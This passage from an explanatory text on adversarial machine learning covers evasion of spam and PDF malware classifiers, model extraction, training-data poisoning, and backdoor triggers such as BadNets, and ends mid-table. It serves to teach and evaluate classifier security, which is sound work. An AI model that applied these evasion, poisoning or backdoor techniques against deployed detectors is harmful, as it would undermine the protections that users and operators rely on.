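| Knowledge | Perfect: the features, the type of classifier, the weights and the threshold |
| Influence | Test data only |
| Permitted changes | Add or misspell any words, up to n_max per spam message; legitimate mail stays as it is |

The training data and the filter's feedback don't matter here, because they would tell the spammer nothing that the weights do not. Since a lower score looks more legitimate, the attack problem becomes:

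minimize Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ′ subject to Σᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

Here x is the original message, x′ is the altered one, and the sum in the constraint is the number of changed words. The spammer solves the problem by going through the words from largest to smallest absolute weight, adding those with negative weights and misspelling those with positive ones, until the budget runs out.

The share advertisement has a score of 6, and the filter blocks anything above 0. With a budget of one word, the spammer adds "campus" (−4), which lowers the score to 2, and the filter still blocks the message. With a budget of two, the spammer also adds "university" (−3), and the message gets through with a score of −1. With a budget of three, the spammer also misspells "start" (2) and reaches −3. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model would have stopped at two, because every change carried a penalty. Here changes within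 the budget carry no penalty, so the spammer uses all of them.

Biggio and colleagues ran this attack on a public collection of real email, training on 10,000 messages and testing on the next 10,000 in chronological order. They compared eight filters, which were linear SVMs and logistic regression classifiers (also linear), each type using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They measured the share of spam caught, averaged over the settings that block at most 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well. Their performance diverged as n_max rose, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every value of n_max. The attack defeated every filter completely between 30 and 50 changed words.

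To build such a test set, a designer also has to decide how many of the samples are attacks. Biggio and colleagues use a variable A (not the objective A above) that is true for samples that the attacker has altered and false for the rest. For each class Y, the distribution of the feature vectors X is then a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) p(A = false | Y)

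The spam experiment altered all the spam and none of the legitimate mail, but the formula also covers spammers who don't disguise their mail. Suppose a filter catches 90% of ordinary spam and no disguised spam. If 30% of spam is disguised, the filter catches 0.7 × 90%, or 63%, of all spam.

Changing one entry in the table at a time shows what each contributes.

*Knowledge.* Suppose the spammer has only surrogate data and estimates the weights as −4 for "university", 3 for "start" and −2 for "campus". With a budget of two, the spammer adds "university" and misspells "start". The real score is then 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, and the filter blocks the message. Adding "campus" as a third change gets the message through, so the spammer needs one more change than if the weights were known.

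If the permitted changes let the spammer misspell words but not add any, the spammer must misspell all five words that marked the message as an advertisement to get the score down to 0. The message then gets through, but few people would buy shares after reading it.

*Attack specificity.* A spammer targeting a single victim cares about one message instead of thousands. The spammer optimizes each message separately, so the best changes to that message stay the same. Only the measure of success changes, from the share of spam that gets through to whether this message gets through.

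*Error specificity* is whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label or will accept any wrong label. If a mail provider sorts mail into inbox, promotions and spam, an error-generic spammer accepts either of the first two. An error-specific spammer who wants only the inbox may have to change more words.

*Influence.* A spammer who can affect the training data can change the filter's weights instead of changing the advertisement. The spammer does this by first sending harmless messages about portfolios and winners, like the shopping advice that helped the watch advertisement get past the filter.

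*Security violation.* An attacker who wants to make the filter unusable can't do it by disguising spam, and under the table's assumptions can't change legitimate mail. The attacker therefore also needs influence over the training data, as in the attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues. Because not every goal is achievable with every capability, a designer can sometimes rule out an attack before computing anything.

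Biggio and colleagues worked through two more scenarios in which several entries differ at once. In one, an impostor targets a system that checks both face and fingerprint, trying to pass as a particular client. The impostor knows who the client is and which traits the system checks, but not how it combines them, and can fake only one of them. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system normally accepted 0.1% of impostors, but it accepted about 10% of those with a fake face and about 70% of those with a fake fingerprint. The simulation assumed perfect fakes, which Biggio and colleagues conceded may be too pessimistic, so these figures may overstate a real impostor's success. Still, they give good reason to doubt that checking two traits is always safer than checking one. Many people had believed such systems were safer because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

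The other scenario was an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like by counting the byte values in each packet. The attacker can insert packets into the training data but does not change the later intrusions. The attacker shuffles the bytes of an intrusive packet to make a harmless one with the same counts, and the detector learns from it that such counts are normal. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of γ, the RBF kernel's rate of decay. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 was slightly better than γ = 0.01. It became worse once the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data, while the detector with γ = 0.01 barely changed until the share exceeded 30%. A large γ produces a narrow peak around each training point, including the attacker's, and the later intrusions fall under those peaks.

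### The grid of attacks

The survey classifies the main attacks by the security violation they cause and the data the attacker can change. Biggio has since filled the gaps, and the table shows later additions in italics.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data** | Evasion (adversarial examples) | *Sponge attacks* | Model extraction; model inversion; *membership inference* |
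| **Training data** | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that maximizes errors; *sponge poisoning* | *Poisoning that makes later privacy leaks easier* |

The survey left two boxes empty. Biggio (2021) filled the upper one with sponge attacks in *Machine Learning Security*, the slides for a university course. These attacks use inputs that make a deep network consume more energy. Sponge poisoning has the same effect but works through the training data. The other box, for privacy attacks through the training data, is filled in the version Biggio showed in October 2025.

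Sponge attacks do not quite fit the grid, whose availability heading covers misclassifications that compromise normal operation. A sponge attack can drain a battery even when the network gives the right answer. These attacks do fit the broader definition in the survey's text, which counts anything that compromises the normal functions available to legitimate users as an availability violation.

In the privacy column, the attacker queries the classifier to learn something confidential. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker keeps adjusting an input to raise the classifier's score until the input resembles, for example, a registered user's face. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the classifier itself.

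Some models are very easy to copy. As Kumar and Mehta explain, logistic regression computes its confidence c from the input x by a simple formula:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

w·x is the weighted sum of the features and β is a constant. Since ln(c / (1 − c)) equals w·x + β, every query gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries reveal all of them. An attacker would need eight queries to recover a filter of this kind whose features are the seven words of the share advertisement. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed thousands, partly because they saw only verdicts, not confidence values.

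An attack in one box of the grid can help an attacker carry out an attack in another. For example, an attacker with limited knowledge can first extract the model and then plan an evasion attack with nearly perfect knowledge. The grid also leaves out how much an attacker knows and how strong an attack is, so each box contains attacks that differ greatly in difficulty.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and testing at several levels

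Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule that Huang and colleagues had taken from cryptography, is that a designer should not have unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A designer who fills in θ may be tempted to break this rule by assuming an ignorant attacker, because the classifier will then do well in the test. The opposite of the principle is security by obscurity, where the designer relies on the attacker not finding out how the system works.

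In cryptography, designers can usually assume that the attacker knows the whole method and keep only the key secret, since a key is easy to replace. A classifier's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, but the classifier cannot do its job without producing outputs, and each output reveals a little about the weights. Like Huang and colleagues, Biggio suggests in the course slides that designers assume the attacker knows the algorithm and can get some information about the training data.

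In Trieste, Biggio presented recent defences for deep networks as clear violations of the principle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken several of them in 2018 with attacks designed for each defence. According to Biggio, the original tests had been too optimistic because the simulated attackers did not know about the defence and were therefore easy to stop.

A designer can also assume too strong an attacker. No filter withstands a spammer who can rewrite the whole message, so testing against that spammer would not help the designer choose a filter. Biggio therefore recommends testing under different levels of knowledge and capability. For each level of knowledge, the designer plots the classifier's performance as the attack strength increases, producing a security evaluation curve. The gap between the curves for perfect and limited knowledge shows how much protection comes from what the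 attacker doesn't know, and whether that protection would still be enough if the attacker could change a few more words.

The Cagliari group wrote secml, an open-source library that runs such tests. The course slides reduce the resulting curve to a "security value", which is the mean accuracy under attack, and a level of low, medium or high. The mean does not show the shape of the curve. A filter that is 100% accurate against up to ten changed words and useless beyond that can have the same mean as one that is 50% accurate throughout. The first is clearly better if readers stop trusting an advertisement after ten changes.

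## How does the model test a classifier against evasion?

Every point on a security evaluation curve depends on how good the simulated attack is. The best attack on a linear spam filter is easy to find, because the spammer only has to sort the words by weight. A nonlinear classifier has no such list of weights. In 2013, two researchers concluded from a failed attack that nonlinear classifiers are hard to evade.

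### A puzzle about PDF files

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented a malware detector that uses only a file's structure, not its content. Its features are paths through that structure, such as /Pages/Count or /OpenAction/JS, each set to 1 if the file contains the path and 0 if not. Malicious files tend to run JavaScript as soon as they are opened, and they often lack the metadata found in ordinary documents. In laboratory tests, the detector caught 99.88% of malicious files.

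Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knows the trained classifier and can add things to a file but not remove them, since removing something might stop the malware from working. They took the harmless file that the classifier accepted with the most confidence and copied all its features into the feature vectors of 5,000 malicious files. Against a linear SVM, this cut the detection rate to about 50%. Against an SVM with an RBF kernel, the number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. (Two in 5,000 is 0.04%, though the paper gives 0.025%.)

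They had no rigorous explanation, but since the same attack worked on the linear classifier, they concluded that the RBF classifier's robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation". They also suggested that a classifier can be easy to explain or hard to evade, but not both. Decision trees were the easiest to understand and the easiest to evade, while the RBF classifier was almost impossible to interpret.

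The trouble is that copying a harmless file is an attack for linear classifiers. There, a feature with a negative weight lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains. In an RBF classifier, the effect of a feature depends on all the others. Suppose a detector uses only x, the number of times the keyword /Comment occurs, and has learned from one malicious file with no comments and one legitimate file with four. With γ = 0.1 and both support vectors weighted equally, its score might be:

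g(x) = exp(−0.1x²) − exp(−0.1(x − 4)²) + 0.1

The detector blocks any file that scores above 0, and a malicious file without comments scores 0.90. With three comments the score is −0.40 and with five it is −0.72, so the file gets through. With ten it is 0.07, and the detector blocks the file again because it no longer resembles the legitimate example. Copying every feature of a harmless file can fail in a similar way, because the malicious features are still there and the combined file may be far from both the legitimate and the malicious examples.

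Šrndić and Laskov had shown that a classifier resisted one attack, which was designed for a different kind of classifier. Biggio and Roli object that we can learn nothing useful from this result about whether a stronger attack would succeed.

### Following the gradient

Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published an attack that works on linear and nonlinear classifiers alike. Šrndić and Laskov were among the authors. The attacker wants a malicious sample x to pass as legitimate and may change it by at most d_max:

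minimize g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance suited to the application, such as the number of words changed. Biggio and colleagues push the score g(x′) as low as the budget allows, because the designer could move the threshold slightly to block a sample that scores just below 0. Much of the later work on deep networks instead looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

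They solve the problem by *projected gradient descent*:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x′.
2. Take a small step in the opposite direction, which is where the score falls fastest.
3. If the step goes outside the permitted region, project the result back onto the edge of the region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

Gradient descent lets an attacker evade the classifier without inverting its complicated transformation, which Šrndić and Laskov had thought necessary. The attacker only has to know which small change to the current sample lowers the score. In the example with comments, the slope at x = 0 is −0.16, so adding a comment lowers the score. The slope is still negative at four comments but positive at five, so the attacker stops there, at the lowest score that any whole number of comments can give. When features are counts or words, the attacker cannot take arbitrarily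 small steps, so it picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient and lowers the score.

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the attacker changes the best feature until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next best. The spammer with the share advertisement found the same order by sorting the words by weight, so that method is a special case of gradient descent.

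### When the descent gets stuck

The gradient describes how the score changes only near a sample. In the example, a file with twenty comments has a score of 0.1, and the slope there is practically zero. Gradient descent would stop at once, even though the detector accepts files with five comments. Descent can also lead to regions with no training data. An attacker using a surrogate has little reason to trust its score there, because no training data there forced the surrogate and the real classifier to agree.

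Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones:

minimize g(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the attacker's n legitimate samples xᵢ. The kernel k is largest when x′ is close to xᵢ, and h sets how far its influence reaches. The term disappears when λ = 0. When λ is large, the attacker mostly imitates legitimate samples, which Biggio and colleagues call *mimicry*. Mimicry can lead the attacker out of a flat region, but by a less direct route, so the attack may need more changes to reach the same score.

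In his course slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, Biggio (2022) later recommended a simpler solution. The search starts from a sample that already belongs to the target class, which makes the extra term unnecessary.

### Experiments on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first showed the attack on images of handwritten digits, where the results are easy to see. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 so that the SVM would classify it as a 7. They limited the total change in brightness to 5,000 units, about 2.5% of what it would take to turn an all-black image white. Without mimicry, the score fell quickly, and the classifier labeled the image a 7 though it looked only faintly like one. Adding mimicry slowed the fall and produced a final image that looked like a blend of the two digits. Biggio's slides label the classifier as an RBF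 SVM, but the paper specifies a linear one. If the paper is right, this demonstration is not evidence about whether nonlinear classifiers are safer.

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. The researchers split them at random into training and test halves five times, and used the counts of about 100 keywords as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none, a realistic limit because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. For each classifier, the researchers set the threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless files (Biggio's slides say 1%) and measured the share of malicious files it missed.

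With perfect knowledge and no mimicry, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. In most cases the attack added the same keyword, /Linearized, repeatedly, because it lowered the score the most. The RBF classifier was harder to evade, but it also missed more files as the attacker was allowed more changes. With mimicry, the attack succeeded far more often against one version of the RBF classifier, but it became less effective against the linear SVM because mimicry made its route to evasion less direct.

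Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either SVM. But their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. The attack worked much better when the researchers added mimicry. If they had tried only the first version, they could have drawn the same kind of wrong conclusion about neural networks that Šrndić and Laskov had drawn about RBF classifiers.

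In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a surrogate on 100 other files, labelled by the target classifier. Without mimicry, attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than those made with perfect knowledge. Using the true labels of the 100 files instead of the target's labels made little difference, because the target classified almost all of them correctly.

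This shows that keeping the parameters and training data secret gives little protection against an attacker who already knows this much about the rest of the system. The surrogate's training data came from the same collection as the target's, and real attackers may not be able to get such data. According to Biggio's slides, later work found that how well an attack transfers depends on how vulnerable the target is and how closely the two models' gradients align. Pushing the score well below the threshold also helps the attack transfer, because a sample that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's if the two differ slightly.

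*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDF files, describes these results as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable to evasion. The results do not show how often the attack would have beaten the detector of Šrndić and Laskov, which used different features and far more training data. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a PDF malware detector built by others, and reported that even simple attacks substantially reduced its accuracy. A defence proposed for PDFrate worked only against the exact attack its designers had expected.

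The 2013 attack produces a feature vector, and the attacker must still make a working file that matches it. This is fairly easy for keyword counts, since the attacker can insert comments or blank pages, but it may be hard for other features. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoided the problem by randomly changing the PDF files themselves and searching for variants that the detector classifies as benign but that still behave maliciously.

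### Building and reading a security evaluation curve

To draw a security evaluation curve, the designer fixes the attacker's goal and knowledge, then picks a series of budgets, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 changed words. For each budget, the designer attacks every malicious test sample and records how many the classifier still catches. The first point, at a budget of zero, is the ordinary test result. For detectors, the threshold should always allow the same share of false alarms, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would look perfectly secure.

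Biggio and Roli illustrate the use of the curve with two hypothetical classifiers, of which the more accurate is the less secure. In this made-up example of the same kind, the numbers are the share of spam that two filters catch:

| Words changed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 99% | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Filter B | 96% | 90% | 80% | 45% |

A would do better in an ordinary test. But B is better if spammers change five or more words, and its lead grows quickly as they change more. A designer who expects only some spammers to change their messages can combine the columns. If a share p of spam has ten changed words and the rest has none, A catches 99 − 59p percent and B catches 96 − 16p percent. B is therefore the better choice when p is above about 7%, or roughly one spam message in fourteen.

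A measured curve gives an upper bound on how well the classifier would do against the best attacker, because a better attack might lower any point on it. Under the best attack, the curve can never rise as the attacker's budget grows, because an attacker who may change ten words can choose to change only five. If a measured curve does rise, the simulated attacks were weaker than they could have been.

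### Several classes and a robot

A classifier with more than two classes usually computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and picks the class with the highest. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, extended the 2013 attack to this case with a single quantity, the lead of class k over its strongest rival:

Ω(x) = fₖ(x) − max f_l(x), taken over all classes l other than k

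In an error-generic attack, k is the true class and the attacker *minimizes* Ω until some other class wins, whereas in an error-specific attack, k is the class the attacker wants and the attacker *maximizes* Ω. Suppose a robot's classifier scores an image of a detergent bottle 2.0 for detergent, 1.2 for sponge and 0.5 for cup. An error-generic attacker starts with Ω = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 and will probably get the bottle classified as a sponge, the class with the next-highest score. An error-specific attacker who wants a cup starts with Ω = 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 and has a larger gap to close.

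Melis and colleagues tested both attacks on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognize objects that a person shows it. Retraining a deep network on the robot would take too much computing power, so the robot uses a fixed network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, to turn each image into 4,096 numbers. A small classifier learns from these numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is the gradient of the small classifier multiplied by that of the deep network, so the attacker can treat the two as one system.

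The images showed 28 objects, four each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates. As the permitted ℓ₂ change grew, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM lost accuracy at a similar rate, so the nonlinear classifier had no advantage here. According to Biggio and Roli, the changes became barely visible only at distances above 150 to 200. Each image has 49,152 colour values, and a distance of 150 spread evenly over them changes each value by less than one level on a scale from 0 to 255.

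Melis and colleagues also changed images by a distance of 10, both in random directions and in the direction an attack would take. The random changes shifted the 4,096 numbers by 0.022 on average, and the adversarial ones shifted them by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. A test with random noise would have missed the problem, just as random dictionary words would seldom get spam past a filter.

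In another test, the attacker could alter only the pixels on the detergent's label. The change was easier to see, but the classifier still classified the bottle as a cup, which suggests that somebody could fool the robot by putting a sticker on a real bottle. Melis and colleagues did not print a sticker, but they cited other researchers' finding that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

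A third classifier was an RBF SVM that rejected any image for which no class had a positive score. Its accuracy rose at small budgets, then fell more slowly than that of the other two. Melis and colleagues thought that slightly altered images landed in regions without training data, where the classifier rejected them. That is plausible, but it also means that a better attack was available. Ω does not account for rejection, so the attacker was working against a classifier without the defence, and the test probably overstated how well the defence worked.

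### Checking the attack

Other researchers made similar mistakes when they tested defences for deep networks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a group that included Biggio and Roli, identified six ways in which a gradient attack can fail even though successful attacks exist. For each, they gave a warning sign that software can detect automatically:

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Repair |
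|---|---|---|
| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Approximate the part of the model that blocks it |
| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more | Average over many such changes |
| The code is faulty | The attack succeeds along the way, but the program returns a later point that fails | Keep the best point found |
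| The attack stops too early | The loss is still falling in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack leaves out part of the defence | It beats the surrogate but not the real target | Include the whole defence in the objective |
| The attack is stuck | It fails even with no limit on the changes | Use a different objective |

Without mimicry, the PDF attack on neural networks got stuck in a similar way, and the attack on the robot's rejection rule left out part of the defence. The faulty code is more surprising because it was in the four most widely used attack libraries.

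Pintor and colleagues applied the repairs to seven published defences. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image up to a fixed limit. It was between 32% and 95% in the original tests and at most 9% after the repairs. One defence had scored 48% because its designers ran the attack for only 10 steps, and with 100 steps it dropped to 0%. Another, a rejection method from the Cagliari group itself, dropped from 75% to 3%.

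The results show that the warning signs work, but not how common such errors are, because Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences knowing that the original tests were wrong. As a check, they also tested an undefended network and one trained on adversarial examples. Neither triggered a warning, and their robust accuracies were 0% and 48% respectively. Six more recent models, with robust accuracies of 47% to 90%, all triggered the last warning in the table. Pintor and colleagues call those results unreliable, but they did not repair the attacks, so this test doesn't show how far the figures would fall. A model that triggers no warnings may still be insecure.

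A designer also has to choose among many attacks, and their inventors have tested them on different models with different amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, another group with Biggio and Roli, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could use the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. They scored the attacks by the area under the security evaluation curve, since a stronger attack pushes the curve down and leaves less area:

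score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and A is the area for the attack being scored. A* is the area for an ideal attack that uses the smallest successful change any tested attack found for each image. ε₀ is the size of change at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, an attack that has no effect leaves an area of 9. If the ideal attack leaves 3 and the attack being scored leaves 5, its score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 3), or about 67%.

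Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. On small photographs with a limit on the ℓ₁ norm, the original version of the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. By default, the ART version started over from five random points instead of one, which used up its allowance too soon. But on larger photographs with a limit on the ℓ₂ norm, the original scored 36.2%, while a version with a different default loss function scored 95.9%. An engineer who picked the weaker version could easily mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one.

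No attack averaged 100% across the models, so Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several. The best attack for changing as few pixels as possible was σ-zero, which Cinà, Biggio and others had developed, though the code and rules of the comparison are public. The benchmark covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers, so anyone testing a spam filter or a PDF detector still has to compare attacks without it.

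## How does poisoning differ from evasion?

In all of these tests, the attacker changes the inputs the classifier receives and leaves the classifier alone. A poisoning attacker changes what the classifier learns. The same message can do both. The words "university" (−3) and "campus" (−4) get the share advertisement past the filter. But if recipients report such messages as spam and the filter trains on enough of them, it learns to treat the two words as signs of spam, and on Biggio's slides both weights rise to +1. A genuine message about a university campus, with no other words the filter knows, then scores 2 instead of −7, and the filter blocks it. The filter also blocks the disguised advertisement, which now scores 8.

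### Different access at a different time

Anyone who can send an email can attempt evasion, but a poisoning attacker needs a way to influence the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that attackers can seldom alter an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one. Security companies collect malware from public repositories and from honeypots, which are machines deliberately left vulnerable to attract attacks. PDFrate, the PDF malware detector that Šrndić and Laskov attacked, lets users confirm or correct its verdicts, so a malicious user could submit false feedback.

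A poisoning attacker acts before training is finished and has to predict what the learning algorithm will do with the data, whereas an evasion attacker can study or probe the finished classifier. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), classifiers that retrain on data collected during use are possible targets for poisoning, especially if nobody checks the labels. Barreno and colleagues note that even then, someone attacking a spam filter must ensure that it trains on the planted messages before the real spam campaign starts.

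Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006. In one of the best-known early cases, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley attacked the SpamBayes spam filter in 2008 with messages that contained many ordinary words. A "dictionary" attack aims to block legitimate mail in general, while a "focused" attack aims to block one particular message. The attacker wants the attack messages labeled as spam but doesn't need to control the labels, because the messages look like spam and the victim labels them that way.

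In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues used junk traffic to poison the backbone-network detector described earlier. Both attacks relied on how one particular learner worked, so neither carried over easily to other learners.

### A problem inside a problem

An evasion attacker who changes a word can immediately compute the new score. A poisoning attacker who changes a training example has to retrain the classifier to find out what the change did. This makes poisoning a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimization contains another:

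maximize L(D_val, w*) over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

subject to w* ∈ arg min ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w), over all w

In the second line, the learner trains as usual on the clean data D_tr combined with the attacker's samples D_c′, picking the parameters w* that minimize its objective ℒ, the loss plus any regularization. In the first line, the attacker picks the samples that maximize the resulting classifier's loss L on D_val, a separate set of clean examples. D_val is clean because the attacker wants to cause errors on normal inputs. To cause particular errors, the attacker instead gives the examples in D_val the desired wrong labels and *minimizes* the loss.

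Trial and error is too slow. If the attack sample is a 784-pixel image, testing the effect of brightening each pixel would require training the model 784 times, just to find the direction of the first small step.

The attacker can avoid this by using what is known about the end of training. Suppose a detector learns the normal volume of traffic, w, as the average of its training data. This is the value that minimizes ½Σ(xᵢ − w)², and at the minimum the slope is zero:

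Σᵢ (xᵢ − w) + (x_c − w) = 0

Here x_c is the attacker's data point, and the sum covers the clean points. The equation has to hold wherever the attacker puts x_c. With 99 clean points, raising x_c by 1 therefore raises w by 1/100, and the attacker can work this out without retraining.

The same reasoning works for any learner with a smooth objective that reaches a minimum. Differentiating the condition ∇_w ℒ = 0 with respect to the attack point gives

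∂w*/∂x_c = −(∇²_w ℒ)⁻¹ ∇_x_c ∇_w ℒ

The matrix ∇²_w ℒ holds the second derivatives of the objective. In the traffic example, it is the single number 100, and the mixed derivative on the right is −1, which again gives 1/100. By the chain rule, the attacker multiplies this result by the gradient of L with respect to the parameters to find which way to move x_c. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions generalize "the slope is zero" to also cover problems with constraints.

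### The attack on support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues applied this idea to SVMs in the 2012 paper, which won the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) Test of Time Award ten years later. For an SVM, the KKT conditions sort the training points into three groups by mᵢ = yᵢg(xᵢ) − 1. Points on the edge of the empty strip have mᵢ = 0. Points safely outside it have mᵢ > 0 and a weight αᵢ of zero, so they have no influence. Points inside the strip or on the wrong side have mᵢ < 0 and the maximum weight, C. The yᵢαᵢ must also sum to zero.

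If the attack point moves very slightly, the points on the edge stay on the edge. The weights and the constant b must therefore change in a way that satisfies

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + yᵢ db + α_c dQᵢ_c = 0 for every point i on the edge

Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0

The sums run over the points on the edge, and Qᵢⱼ stands for yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), the similarity of two points, multiplied by −1 if their labels differ. The equations are linear and there are as many of them as unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly. The solution shows how the move changes the classifier and hence the validation loss.

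The attack starts with a copy of a training example, gives the copy the wrong label, and moves it in small steps that raise the loss, updating the SVM after each step. The steps must be small because the equations hold only while every point stays in its group. If the attack point ends up safely outside the strip, α_c and the gradient become zero, and the point stops moving. The method also finds only a local maximum, so a better attack point may exist.

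Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images, used 500 others as validation data, and measured the error on about 2,000 test images. Before the attack, the SVMs misclassified 2–5% of the test images. A single attack image raised this to 15–20%, much more than the same image did with only its label changed. The optimized images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 got a straighter lower part.

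These figures come from individual runs that the paper presents as examples. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over repeated runs with more attack images, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied a lot between runs. One image also matters far more among 100 than among 100,000. The experiment shows that an SVM can be very sensitive to a well-chosen training point, but it doesn't show how many points it would take to ruin a classifier in actual use.

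The attacker in the experiment also knew the training data and chose the labels. Biggio and colleagues call such knowledge of the data generally unrealistic, though they suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. Control over the labels is harder to replace in a spam filter, where users decide what counts as spam. The attack on SpamBayes works with correct labels, but an attack that needs a wrong label fails unless users happen to make that mistake.

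### Poisoning neural networks

The KKT method is impractical for deep networks. The matrix of second derivatives has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a small network with 450,000 parameters it has about 200 billion entries. Engineers also often stop training before the network reaches an exact minimum, in which case the slope is not zero and the equations do not hold.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, a group that included Biggio and Roli, replaced the condition at the end of training with the steps that lead there:

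wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w ℒ(wₜ), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Here η is the size of each step. Since each step depends smoothly on the attack point, the chain rule can be applied backward from the final parameters to the first step to compute the attack point's influence. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running the training in reverse. The method can also stop after a limited number of steps T, before training finishes.

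Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the method on small classifiers with 100 training examples. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and as much as 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. Attack points computed on one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other but did less damage to the network. Attack points computed on the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

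They also tried an attack aimed at one particular error, making a linear classifier for all ten digits read 8s as 3s. The attacker added up to 40 images to the 1,000 the classifier learned from. The error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the other digits were barely affected.

Poisoning was much less effective against a convolutional network, the kind of deep network commonly used for images. Ten attack images among 1,000 raised its error only slightly, and not significantly. The same number of images, optimized against a linear classifier, raised that classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least to very small amounts of poison. But they tested one network on three digits and optimized the images one at a time, so the attack may have been too weak. The PDF experiments on evasion had already shown that a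 weak attack can easily make a neural network look robust.

### Backdoors

Attackers have had more success with deep networks when they don't try to raise the overall error. In 2017, Gu and colleagues described an attack called BadNets, in which a customer pays an outside company to train a network and the company plants a backdoor. In the example that Biggio and Roli reproduce, a network reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the sign carries a mark called the trigger. The attacker adds marked stop signs labeled "speed limit" to the training data, and the network learns to associate the mark with that label.

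The network still recognises stop signs without the mark, so a customer who measures its accuracy on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong. This is why the grid of attacks lists backdoors as poisoning attacks that violate integrity. In the Trieste slides, Biggio explains that the mislabelled examples lie far from the rest of the training data. The network can assign that region to any class without making more errors on ordinary inputs.

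Biggio presents "backdoor" as a new name for what earlier papers called poisoning integrity attacks. The two share a goal, and the watch advertisement that Barreno and colleagues disguised as advice to shoppers belongs in the same box of the grid as a backdoor attack. But their spammer could later send the advertisement unchanged, whereas a backdoor attacker must also add the trigger to the input at test time.

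Backdoors require access to both training and test data. In ordinary evasion, the attacker tailors changes in the input to a classifier that is already trained, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger before or during training and can then use it on many inputs.

### Three kinds of poisoning

The grid has one box for all poisoning that violates integrity. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a follow-up survey whose authors again include Biggio and Roli, split it in two:

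| Kind of poisoning | Violation | Change at test time | Effect on a reader of road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Availability | None | It misreads many signs |
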